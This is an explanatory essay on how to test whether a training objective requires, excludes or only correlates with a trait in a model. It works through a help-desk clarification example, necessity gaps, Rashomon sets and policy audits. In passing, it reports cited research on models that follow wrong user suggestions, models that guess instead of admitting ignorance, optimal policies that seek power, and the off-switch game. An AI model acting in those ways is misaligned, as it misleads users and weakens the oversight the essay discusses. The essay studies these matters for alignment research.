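# How to test whether an objective requires a trait

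## What it means for an objective to require a trait

Training a machine-learning system means repeatedly adjusting a program's internal numbers so that the program scores better on some measure. The measure is usually narrow, and the trained system usually has many properties that the measure does not cover. For example, a developer may score a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) only on whether its final answers are correct. The trained model may also state how confident it is, ask what the user meant, write out its reasoning in readable steps, or contain an internal model of the world it deals with. The measure requires some of these properties, meaning that no system could score as well without them, but a system without the others could have scored just as high.

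The difference affects whether a trait people value will survive further training, and whether a trait they dislike can be removed without hurting performance.

### Objectives, policies and traits

Suppose a bicycle courier earns one pound for every parcel that reaches its address by six o'clock. The pound is the reward, a number attached to what happens. The objective is the quantity that training maximises, which here is the courier's average pay over a stated set of situations, the working days of a year. Those situations are part of the objective because the best plan for July may fail in snow. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in each situation, such as which parcel to take first or what to do when nobody answers the door. An optimal policy is one whose expected reward no other policy exceeds. There may be several optimal policies, for example when two routes take equally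 long.

The policy class is the set of policies under consideration, and "no other policy" means no other policy in that class. For example, one class might contain every route open to a cyclist, and a smaller one only the routes the cyclist can remember without a map. A trait is a property that a policy, or the system carrying it out, either has or lacks, such as delivering the heaviest parcels first.

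Reinforcement learning applies the same scheme to programs. A scoring rule gives each of the program's outputs a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make outputs that scored well more probable. For a language model, a situation is a prompt, and the policy assigns a probability to each possible reply. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reward for training models to reason, which is 1 if the answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The objective is then the share of questions the model gets right, and the policy class might be every policy a network of a given size can compute.

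### Behavioural and internal traits

A behavioural trait is something a system does, while an internal trait is part of how the system does it. For example, a courier who turns left at the church shows a behavioural trait. Whether the courier relies on a mental map or a memorised list of turns is an internal trait, and someone watching on an ordinary day couldn't tell which it was.

In language models, asking for clarification is a behaviour, and the internal state one would expect behind it is recognising that a question is unclear. A model can recognise ambiguity without asking about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous ("Who was the president?", with no year). When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged a good majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 per cent. When given the questions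 alone, the models typically answered more than 95 per cent of the time, and even those most likely to ask for clarification did so on only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous ones. These were older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 60 to 80 per cent figure overstates how well they recognised ambiguity, because many also called clear questions ambiguous. The gap is still far too wide to infer the internal trait from the behaviour.

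Systems with different internals can also behave identically. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct two small networks, one with loops and one without, whose outputs at a fixed delay match exactly for every input. An objective that scores only outputs must give two such systems the same score. It can therefore require an internal trait only if all the best-scoring systems in the class have that trait.

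Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this condition holds in one case. They show that any agent that reliably chooses well across a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a world model, meaning an approximation of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. For example, a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a long series of steps or find an engineer has to weigh how likely each option is to succeed. The requirement disappears for goals that concern only the very next step. They count the model as present when an observer could work it out from the agent's choices alone, so the theorem leaves open how a network stores it.

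### Required, correlated and excluded traits

An objective requires a trait if every optimal policy in the class has it, and excludes a trait if no optimal policy in the class has it. A correlated trait tends to occur with high reward, but some equally good policy lacks it.

Suppose all the courier's addresses lie across a river with a single bridge. Crossing the bridge is then required, unless the class includes couriers with boats. If the parcels fill the whole day, a two-hour lunch is excluded. The best-paid couriers may also know most of the shopkeepers by name, because couriers learn both the names and the short cuts over years on the job. But a newcomer with a good map could earn as much without knowing anyone, so knowing the shopkeepers is only correlated with high pay.

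Selective breeding for one trait can also change others correlated with it. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) compares this to reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable, along with whatever else those outputs have in common. In the paper's simulation, which used 512 prompts with 16 possible replies each, every reply had a hidden quality that set its chance of reward and a trait that had no influence on reward. Under the same reward rule, training made the trait more common if it was initially more common among good replies, and less common if it was initially more common among poor ones.

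They also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, putting another person's suggested answer in the prompt and rewarding only correctness. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. When they were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no influence by the end. A model that did the sums would earn full reward, so this objective excludes following wrong suggestions in the class of all policies. Training can thus amplify a trait that no optimal policy has. Correlation depends on the outputs a model produces at the time, whereas requirement and exclusion depend on the best policies in the class.

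The most common way of grading language models excludes the trait of admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that most popular benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know" and a request for more context. A guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average and an abstention earns zero, so a model scores highest by guessing. If abstaining earned 0.75 points instead, a model would score highest by abstaining whenever its chance of being right was below 75 per cent. The objective would then require admitting ignorance, as long as some questions fell below that threshold.

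Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, also depends on the scoring rule. Under a right-or-wrong reward, a model with a 70 per cent chance of being right earns 0.7 on average whether it states 70 or 100 per cent confidence. Damani and colleagues subtracted a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). With this penalty, stating 70 per cent earns 0.49 on average and stating 100 per cent earns 0.40. They prove that the best policies always state their true chance of success. On the question-answering task used for training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with the penalty and 0.37 without it, while accuracy barely changed, at 62.1 per cent with the penalty and 63.0 per cent without it.

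Whether an objective requires a trait also depends on how the trait is worded. In the dialogue task of *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model that often asked in the wrong places earned an average reward of 0.486, while a model that never asked earned 0.584. A model that asked on every ambiguous request and no others earned 0.938. In this task, "asks when the request is ambiguous" would therefore be a much better candidate for a required trait than "asks questions".

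### Why it pays to know before training

If an objective requires a desirable trait, further training on that objective tends to preserve the trait, because a policy that lost it would earn less reward. This protection is stronger when losing the trait would reduce reward more.

A desirable trait that is only correlated has no such protection. The right-or-wrong training that Damani and colleagues used for comparison did not constrain calibration. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.53 to 0.37 on the task used for training but grew from 0.40 to 0.46 on average across six others. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) raises a similar worry about the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which people can read for signs of trouble. Earlier training relied mostly on text that humans had written or judged, which favoured legible writing. Rewarding outcomes alone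 may not, especially as developers scale up this kind of training. This is a forecast about a correlated trait, but developers can already ask whether anything in the objective keeps the reasoning legible.

When an objective excludes a trait, a developer who wants that trait is working against the objective. Kalai and colleagues cite a factual test on which OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on plain accuracy than GPT-5-mini. o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. A developer who picks models by that accuracy score will keep picking the one that guesses, whatever other methods they use to encourage candour.

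Undesirable traits raise the opposite concern. If the trait is merely correlated with the objective, some policy earns the same reward without it, though training may not find that policy unaided. If the objective requires the trait, removing it lowers the reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades and does not want to treat them differently by race. Race influences which school a student attended, and the school's teaching quality influences later grades. If the predictor has the school as an input, every optimal policy may respond indirectly to race. Withholding the school prevents this but can make the predictions less accurate. The university can work this out from a causal diagram before training a predictor, while it can still change the inputs or decide that the lost accuracy is acceptable.

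### Reasoning and experiment

We can test whether an objective requires a trait by reasoning about the policy class, without training anything. The trait is required if every policy without it falls short of the best reward, so a single policy that lacks the trait and still earns the best reward is enough to show that it isn't required.

Nayebi (2026) observes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that classical results on decisions under uncertainty show that an optimal controller can work from explicit beliefs about what it cannot see, but not that it must. Nayebi's own theorems do prove necessity, but only for what the tasks test. No theorem can prove that an agent must distinguish two situations if its goals never test the difference.

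The other way is to experiment on trained systems. Researchers disable or weaken the trait in a finished model, put the model in environments where the trait and success are no longer correlated, penalise the trait during training, or remove it and train further to see whether it returns. Ablation means removing or disabling part of a trained model, such as a layer or an internal representation. If performance collapses, the model was relying on that part. Steering means choosing a direction that tracks the trait in the numbers that pass through the model, then adding it to those numbers to strengthen the trait or subtracting it to weaken the trait.

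### From one trained model to the objective

The most common mistake is to infer from a trained model's use of a trait that the objective requires it. Ablation makes this mistake easy to make because it does show what one particular model depends on.

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to sort lists of 16 numbers. Each had two attention layers, which bring in information from other positions in the input. The trained models sorted with perfect accuracy. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some still sorted perfectly and the others got almost no lists right. Among 100 models that differed only in their random starting numbers, 26 needed the second layer. Someone who had trained just one of those 26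 might well have reported that sorting requires two attention layers, but the other 74 are counterexamples to that claim. Slightly increasing the scale of the second layer's starting numbers, from 0.01 to 0.013, made every model depend on that layer, and a similar increase in the first layer's made none depend on the second. The objective was the same in every case.

The verdict holds for the random, fixed-length lists in that objective. The models that used both layers could also sort longer lists, while the single-layer models failed on those and even on short runs of consecutive integers, which random draws hardly ever produce. If the objective included such lists, the single-layer models would no longer count as equally good, and whether it requires both layers would again be an open question.

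He and colleagues found a comparable spread in a different kind of network. They trained thirty networks to track whether a sequence of binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones, and all thirty reached 100 per cent accuracy. The smallest set of internal units that carried the answer contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Despite such differences, trained models may share some internal structure. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes compact sets of internal directions that recur across independently trained transformers and are necessary and sufficient for a task. For instance, six language models shared a single direction that governs whether a verb agrees with its subject. A trait found in one trained model may therefore also appear in the next. But "necessary" here means that each of these models fails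 without its core. The shared direction in six models does not rule out a new network that makes verbs agree with their subjects by some other means.

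## Some, every or most optimal policies: three different claims

"Good policies ask for clarification" can mean that some optimal policy asks, that every optimal policy asks, or that most optimal policies ask. A developer who wants to preserve the habit of asking needs to know which claim is true, and an argument for one may not support the others.

### A help desk that can ask

Suppose a program answers customers' requests, half of which are ambiguous. For example, a customer with two open orders may write "Where is my order?" A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The program always answers clear requests correctly, and a guess on an ambiguous request is right half the time. The program can also ask what the customer meant, which subtracts c from its score and always leads to a correct answer. The policy class contains every rule for when to ask, including rules that ask with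 some probability.

On an ambiguous request, asking earns 1 − c and guessing earns 0.5 on average. Asking about a clear request only wastes c. A policy that asks on a share p of the ambiguous requests, and never on clear ones, therefore earns on average

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × [p(1 − c) + (1 − p) × 0.5] = 0.75 + 0.5p(0.5 − c).

At c = 0.2, the best policy asks on every ambiguous request and earns 0.90, while the best policy that never asks earns 0.75. At c = 0.5, the term with p is zero, so a policy earns 0.75 whether it asks on all, some or none of the ambiguous requests. When c is above 0.5, every question lowers the reward. At c = 0.6, asking on every ambiguous request earns 0.70, and only a policy that never asks earns 0.75.

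Real requests differ in how much a clarifying question helps, so as the penalty for asking rises, asking declines gradually rather than stopping all at once. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a language model, Gemma 2 9B, in simulated conversations. The reward was accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100, minus a penalty for each clarifying question and another for each word of the answer, both stated in the prompt. One set of questions was trivia, much of it ambiguous. For example, a question about how many national basketball championships Louisville has could refer to the men's or the women's team. On this set, the trained model asked for clarification in 55 per cent of conversations when there was no penalty for asking, 43 per cent when the penalty was 2 points and 18 per cent when it was 20.

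Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the same penalties in its prompt but no such training, wrongly asked more often when the penalty was higher. It asked in 24 per cent of conversations when questions carried no penalty and in 50 per cent when the penalty was 20. Knowing what the optimal policies do is therefore not enough to predict what a given model will do.

### What each claim means

If some optimal policy has a trait, the trait is compatible with the objective. At c = 0.5, asking and never asking are both compatible with the help desk's objective. If every optimal policy has the trait, the objective requires it. At c = 0.2, the help desk's objective requires asking.

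Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some change in the variable would change the decision. In their example, an imaginary university gives its grade predictor each applicant's gender, which has no bearing on grades. An optimal predictor could respond to gender, perhaps to break a tie between two equally good predictions. But at least one optimal predictor ignores gender, so there is no response incentive.

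"Most optimal policies have the trait" has no meaning without a way of weighting policies. At c = 0.5 the help desk has infinitely many optimal policies, including one for every value of p from 0 to 1. If all these values get equal weight, 90 per cent of the policies ask on more than a tenth of the ambiguous requests, but hardly any do if nearly all the weight goes to values close to zero.

"Most" may also refer to reward functions rather than policies. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The count gives equal weight to each way of reassigning the same rewards to different states, though the paper notes that designers may be more likely to specify some of these reward functions than others. The theorem doesn't establish what most optimal policies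 do under one particular reward function.

### What follows from what, and what refutes each claim

If every optimal policy has a trait, then most do, however the policies are weighted, and if most do, at least one does. Neither implication holds in reverse.

The step from "every" to "some" assumes that an optimal policy exists. Turner and colleagues work with finitely many states and actions, where every reward function has at least one optimal policy, but an infinite class of policies may have none. Suppose we remove from the help desk's class every policy that asks on all the ambiguous requests. At c = 0.2, the remaining policies can come as close to 0.90 as we like, but none reaches it. "Every optimal policy asks" is then true only because there are no optimal policies, and so is any other claim of the form "every optimal policy does X".

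A single optimal policy without the trait refutes the claim that every optimal policy has it. It doesn't refute the claim that some do, and it usually doesn't settle whether most do. We can refute "most" only by stating how we weight the optimal policies and working out what share of them have the trait.

Refuting the claim that some optimal policy has a trait requires showing that no policy with the trait is optimal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows this for abstention under right-or-wrong grading. Some possible answer always has a chance of being correct, so abstaining is never optimal, however unsure the model is.

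Trained models that have the trait give much weaker support for "every". *When to Ask, When to Answer* trained a program to work out which object in a shop a customer meant. The researchers ran their best training method five times, and the resulting policies agreed on 2,481 of 2,483 test conversations. In every run, more than 99 per cent of decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one object was still possible. But all five runs used the same starting language model and training method, so they can't rule out a different policy that scores as well. Even to support "some", we need a reason to believe that these policies are optimal, such as a proof that no policy can score higher.

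### The necessity gap

The three claims are either true or false, and they leave out how much reward is at stake. The necessity gap measures this:

necessity gap = best reward attainable in the class − best reward attainable in the class without the trait.

If no policy attains a best reward, we use the highest reward that policies can approach as closely as we like. For the trait of asking at all, the help desk's gap at c = 0.2 is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. The gap is zero at c = 0.5, where asking and guessing tie, and above 0.5, where the best policy never asks.

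A positive gap means that every trait-free policy falls short of the best reward by at least that amount, so no trait-free policy is optimal. Everitt and colleagues apply the same comparison to observations. They call an observation material if the best attainable reward drops when the decision-maker no longer receives it. The size of that drop is the necessity gap for using the observation.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) calculates a similar difference for a robot that has a plan. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan to a person who may switch the robot off. Suppose the plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 on average. Proposing the plan is worth 8 on average if the person always judges correctly, because the person stops the plan when it is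 bad. That is 2 more than acting at once, the next best option.

If the plan is certain to be worth 10, waiting for such a person is worth the same as acting. If the person also stops a tenth of good plans by mistake, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10. The measure used by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is then −1, but the necessity gap for waiting is zero because it can't be negative.

In experiments we can usually only estimate the gap. The task in *When to Ask, When to Answer* gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and subtracts 0.1 for each question asked. The best training method averaged 0.940. A model that never asked was right 79.2 per cent of the time and so averaged 0.584, which puts the gap at about 0.36. But these policies may not be the best of their kind, and the estimate would fall if we found a better guesser or rise if we found a better asker.

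The size of the gap also depends on the units of the reward. Kalai and colleagues show that two equivalent scoring rules can discourage guessing on a test. Both give 1 for a correct answer. The first gives 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for an error, while the second gives 0 for abstaining and −3 for an error. The same policies are optimal under both rules, but all differences in reward, including any necessity gap, are four times as large under the second. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range of possible rewards.

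### Allowing a tolerance

Training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so it helps to ask what all sufficiently good policies have in common. We choose a tolerance, the largest shortfall from the best reward that we will ignore. The policies within this tolerance form the near-optimal set.

Every near-optimal policy has the trait if the tolerance is smaller than the necessity gap, but at least one lacks it if the tolerance is larger. At c = 0.2, every help-desk policy within 0.10 of the best one asks at least sometimes. A tolerance of 0.20 also admits the policy that never asks.

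*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that raising the tolerance never removes a policy from the near-optimal set, and that the set includes every policy once the tolerance is as large as the range of possible rewards. A claim about every near-optimal policy therefore becomes harder to satisfy as the tolerance grows, while a claim about some near-optimal policy becomes easier.

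Turner also gives a reason not to rely on exact optimality alone. If we draw the rewards for different states at random from a continuous distribution, two patterns of visits to those states have zero probability of tying for best, but many reward functions may still have several patterns that are almost equally good. When only one pattern is best, the objective strictly requires every detail of it, even those that hardly affect the reward. At c = 0.499, for example, the help desk's objective still requires asking, but the gap is only 0.0005.

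An objective can also exclude a behavior over a difference in score that is just as small. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess scores 0.0027 on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so the objective excludes "I don't know" on such a question. But a model that always gave that answer would lose only about 0.27 points per hundred birthdays.

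*When to Ask, When to Answer* includes a trained policy that lacks a trait but would count as near-optimal under a modest tolerance. About 9 per cent of the test conversations needed two or more questions, or could not be resolved within the limit of three. In 84 per cent of these, a policy from one run of GRPO, a standard training method, answered after a single question. It still scored 0.881, which was 0.059 less than the best method. With a tolerance of 0.06, not every near-optimal policy would ask as many questions as the request needs, but every one would probably ask at least sometimes, because never asking lowered the score by about 0.36.

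A small average loss can also include large losses in rare situations. If only 1 in 100 help-desk requests were ambiguous, never asking would lose an average of 0.003 per request at c = 0.2, but 0.3 on each ambiguous request. Turner's definition of a near-optimal policy avoids this problem by requiring the shortfall to stay within the tolerance in every state, so it is the better choice when the rare situations are the ones that matter.

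### A required trait with no gap

Suppose we define the trait as "asks on an ambiguous request with probability exactly 1". At c = 0.2 every optimal policy has this trait, so the objective requires it. But a policy that asks with probability 0.999 earns 0.89985, only 0.00015 less than the optimal 0.90. Policies without the trait can get as close to 0.90 as we like by asking with probability closer to 1, so the necessity gap is zero.

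A positive gap therefore shows that no optimal policy lacks the trait. A zero gap can mean that some optimal policy lacks it, but the gap is also zero when trait-free policies come ever closer to the best reward without reaching it. This can't happen if some trait-free policy is at least as good as all other trait-free policies, and a finite class always has such a policy. If the help desk had only two policies, always asking about ambiguous requests or never asking, the gap for the same trait would be 0.15.

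In practice, a policy that asks with probability 1 is almost indistinguishable from one that asks with probability 0.999. Telling them apart by their average reward would take roughly three and a half million requests for each policy. A language model that samples its replies also usually gives some small probability to replies other than a question, so it may never have the trait as defined, however reliably it asks.

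The remedy is to define the trait with a margin, for example "asks on at least 95 per cent of ambiguous requests". The gap then depends on how demanding the definition is. For the help desk at c = 0.2:

| Trait | Best reward attainable or approachable without it | Necessity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Asks on at least some ambiguous requests | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Asks on at least half of them | 0.825 | 0.075 |
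| Asks on at least 95 per cent of them | 0.8925 | 0.0075 |
| Asks on all of them | 0.90 | 0 |

We can also choose a tolerance and calculate how often a policy must ask to stay within it. A policy that never asks about ambiguous requests loses 0.15, and one that asks about some of them loses proportionally less. Every policy within 0.01 of the best must therefore ask about at least 93 per cent of them. This figure is more useful to a developer than the claim that the objective requires asking, because it shows how often a policy must ask to perform well.

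A claim that an objective excludes a trait also needs a margin. At c = 0.6, the only optimal policy never asks, but a policy that asks on one in every thousand ambiguous requests scores only 0.00005 lower.

### Naming the objective, the situations and the class

If the penalty for asking a question rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the objective no longer requires asking but excludes it. So the claim "a good help desk has to ask" is incomplete until we know how the reward scores questions and errors.

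The gap also depends on how often requests are ambiguous. If a share a of requests is ambiguous, the gap for asking at all is a(0.5 − c), as long as c is below 0.5. If no requests are ambiguous, policies that differ only in how they handle ambiguous requests earn the same reward. The objective then neither requires nor excludes asking on such requests, so a developer who later encounters them can't count on a policy either to ask or to refrain from asking.

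Berant and colleagues' results include a real example of this. Before training, they compared a version of the model that always answered ambiguous questions directly with one that always asked first. Asking raised the accuracy score from 14.3 to 16.3 on trivia, and from 52.3 to 62.7 on questions about financial documents that only the assistant could see. With a penalty of 5 points per question asked, always asking would have raised the net score on the financial questions and lowered it on trivia, leaving aside the penalty for long answers. The low trivia scores suggest that the model often lacked the facts it needed, and learning which team the user meant is little help to a model that doesn't know either team's record.

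The verdict also depends on which policies are in the class. Suppose we add policies that look up a customer's recent orders, and the lookup always reveals which order the customer means. A policy that never asks can then earn 1, and at c = 0.2 the objective excludes asking. *When to Ask, When to Answer* instead gave its policies a list of the objects the customer might mean. For a clear request, the list had only one object, so it revealed whether a question was needed. Deciding when to ask would be harder for a system that had to find the possible objects itself.

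A complete claim about the help desk would be: "Suppose half of requests are ambiguous, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each question carries a penalty of 0.2. Among all policies for when to ask, every one whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best asks on at least 93 per cent of ambiguous requests."

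## How much equally good models differ in their traits

Near-optimal help-desk policies differ only in how often they ask. Neural networks have thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, so networks with almost the same score can differ in many more ways. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that when many different models fit equally well, a good fit doesn't show which of them generated the data. For the same reason, one model's high score doesn't show which of its traits the task requires.

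### Where training ends up

Statisticians call the near-optimal set a Rashomon set, and usually define it with a loss, a measure of error that training tries to make small. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, include every model f in the class for which

expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of a reference model + tolerance.

This set is defined relative to a reference model because the best model in the class is usually unknown. The reference can't perform better than the best model, so the set always contains every model within the tolerance of the best.

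Successful training usually ends somewhere in this set rather than at an exact optimum, because it uses limited data and stops after a limited number of steps. Where it ends also depends on random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Developers control these choices with a seed, a number from which the computer generates them.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained networks in pools of 100 that differed only in such random choices. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, a typical pool averaged 86.7 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Yet for up to about half of the test photographs, at least two near-optimal networks in a pool gave different labels. A photograph counts even if only one network's label differs from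 the rest, so two networks picked at random would disagree less often.

Other differences appear only when conditions change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that changing the random seed can change how a model behaves under stress tests without changing its accuracy on ordinary test data.

### Model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues developed a way to measure how much good models can differ in one trait, their use of a particular input. They start with a single model and scramble the input, giving each case the value from another case chosen at random. The input keeps its usual range of values but no longer carries any information about the outcome. Then

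model reliance = expected loss with the input scrambled ÷ expected loss with the input intact.

A reliance of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. A model that ignores the input has a reliance of exactly 1.

Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on an input among all models in the near-optimal set. If the minimum is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the input. Models that ignore it are therefore outside the near-optimal set, so the necessity gap for using the input is at least as large as the tolerance. If the minimum is 1, at least one good model performs just as well on average when we scramble the input, so not every good model relies on it. If the maximum is low, no good model relies on it much.

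Suppose a shop predicts its ice-cream sales from two thermometers that always agree. Both read +1 on hot days and −1 on cold days, which are equally common. In suitable units, sales equal the reading plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Under squared-error loss, the best prediction is the reading, and its expected loss is 1.

Model A predicts whatever the first thermometer reads. After we scramble that thermometer, the reading is wrong half the time. A wrong reading is off by 2, which adds 4 to the squared error, so the expected loss rises to 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Model B uses only the second thermometer, so scrambling the first doesn't affect it. Model C averages the two, so it is off by 1 when the first thermometer is wrong, and its expected loss rises to 1.5.

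| Model | Loss with both intact | Reliance on the first thermometer | Reliance on the second | Reliance on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: first thermometer only | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B: second thermometer only | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C: average of the two | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The last column shows reliance on the pair of thermometers, measured by replacing both readings with those from the same randomly chosen day. Every optimal model has a reliance of 3 on the pair, although the minimum for each thermometer alone is 1. The objective therefore requires a model to use at least one thermometer, but it doesn't require either one in particular.

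Someone could make the first thermometer look essential by reporting model A, or dispensable by reporting model B. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) measures this freedom to choose with a score from 0 to 1. The score is 1 when no input ranks among the most important in every near-optimal model. That is the case here if we count only each model's top-ranked input.

The maximum can depend heavily on the policy class. If we allow negative weights, a model that doubles the first reading and subtracts the second also has a loss of 1, but its reliance on the first thermometer is 9.

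Fisher and colleagues also propose a conditional version that scrambles an input only among cases where the other inputs are the same. Every model in the table would then have a reliance of 1 on the first thermometer, because on days when the second reads +1, the first always does too. This version measures how much a model loses without the information that only the first thermometer provides, so we can't use it to find out which thermometer a model uses.

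They applied the ordinary version to COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Using records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they studied models that predict a defendant's COMPAS score, with a tolerance of about 10 per cent of the loss. Joint reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Joint reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. In this class, a good model of the score must rely to some extent on the second group but can do without race and sex. COMPAS itself may still use race or sex, because models that relied on them moderately also predicted its scores well.

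Calculating such a range requires searching the whole near-optimal set, which Fisher and colleagues could do for some simple model classes but not for neural networks. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists model classes for which researchers can now compute or approximate the set, including decision trees and one special type of neural network.

Adding models to the class can also make the good ones more alike. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares a set of near-optimal models of several kinds with a set of only decision trees. On one task, each input had similar importance across the models in the mixed set, while some of the trees predicted better after an input was scrambled. A neural network can apparently solve this task perfectly, so including it in the mixed class probably raised the standard too high for weaker models to count as near-optimal.

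### Policies that act alike but differ inside

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) studied policies that make a series of decisions, using a simulated taxi that has to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. They calculated an optimal policy for completing five jobs, then trained 100 networks with different seeds to imitate it.

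Passengers appear at random places, so a few test drives can't show that two policies are identical. The researchers therefore calculated every state each policy could reach and the probability of each move between states. The results were exactly the same for 82 of the 100 networks. Those 82 all completed five jobs with certainty, and the other 18 did not.

The researchers then ranked the taxi's ten inputs by how strongly a small change in each would affect a network's output. The ranking varied across the 82 networks, with fuel level second in some and third in others. But the differences were modest among the 21 networks whose rankings the paper prints, and the same input came first in all of them. That input records whether the run is over, so it presumably has the same value whenever the taxi still has a decision to make. The ranking is therefore a crude guide to what the networks use.

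Giving five of these networks more jobs provided stronger evidence of hidden differences. With six jobs, three still always finished, while the other two finished with probabilities of 0.875 and 0.5. With seven jobs, the five probabilities were 1, 0.94, 0.18, 0 and 0. None could complete nine jobs, although an optimal policy always can. The five-job objective allows a policy that can complete seven jobs but doesn't require one. The experiment doesn't show that the differences in ranking caused the failures, because the networks had matched only in the states they could reach during five jobs.

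### How many questions an audit can take

Gross and colleagues could compare complete policies because the taxi's world is small. In a larger system, an auditor may have to query the policy one situation at a time. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, prove lower bounds on the number of queries such an audit can require.

In one of their examples, a corridor leads at random to one of many rooms, say 1,024. Each of 1,024 candidate policies does something unusual in a different room and otherwise acts like the rest. The unusual action doesn't affect the reward, so all the policies are optimal. The auditor can choose a room, learn exactly what the policy does there, and repeat this before naming the policy.

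After n questions about different rooms, the auditor has found the unusual room with probability n/1,024. Otherwise the auditor has to guess among the 1,024 − n remaining policies. The total chance of success is

n/1,024 + (1,024 − n)/1,024 × 1/(1,024 − n) = (n + 1)/1,024.

Reaching 90 per cent takes 921 questions. If every question could halve the number of candidates, ten would be enough, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. "Exponentially hard" refers to this difference. Doubling the number of policies would add one question to the ten but double the 921.

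The result applies when many near-optimal policies behave differently enough to tell apart, and each question can expose only a few of them. Having many policies isn't enough. For example, an 8-by-8 grid has 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners, but an auditor can identify a policy's route with 14 questions by following it step by step.

Auditing is even harder when the auditor sees only sampled actions. Suppose a policy chooses an action half the time, except that in one of 1,024 places it may choose that action 52 per cent of the time. Detecting this reliably takes on the order of 2.56 million samples.

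These limits affect attempts to refute necessity, because we have to be confident that the supposed counterexample lacks the trait. If the trait appears only in rare situations, a policy may seem to lack it because nobody tested the policy in those situations. The limits apply to auditors who can only observe behaviour, so inspecting how the policy works may be quicker.

### What agreement across seeds shows

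Training with many seeds is a simple way to look for a policy without the trait. One such policy refutes the claim that every near-optimal policy has the trait, provided it performs within the tolerance over all the situations in the objective.

If all the seeds produce the trait, we learn mainly about the training method. When 100 out of 100 runs have the trait, we can be 95 per cent confident that the method produces trait-free policies less than 3 per cent of the time. With five out of five runs, as in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, the same calculation only rules out rates above about 45 per cent. Neither result rules out good trait-free policies that the method never reaches. For example, one starting scale made every one of Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks depend on its second attention layer, so 100 seeds at that scale would all have agreed.

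Networks trained in the usual way also tend to rely on simple features, so they can end up using the same features even when the objective doesn't determine which ones they use. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes tests in which one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the answer perfectly. The trained networks used only the simple feature, and scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance. New networks trained on data without the simple feature reached 100 per cent accuracy using the complex ones. Networks still relied on the simple feature when there were 249 complex ones.

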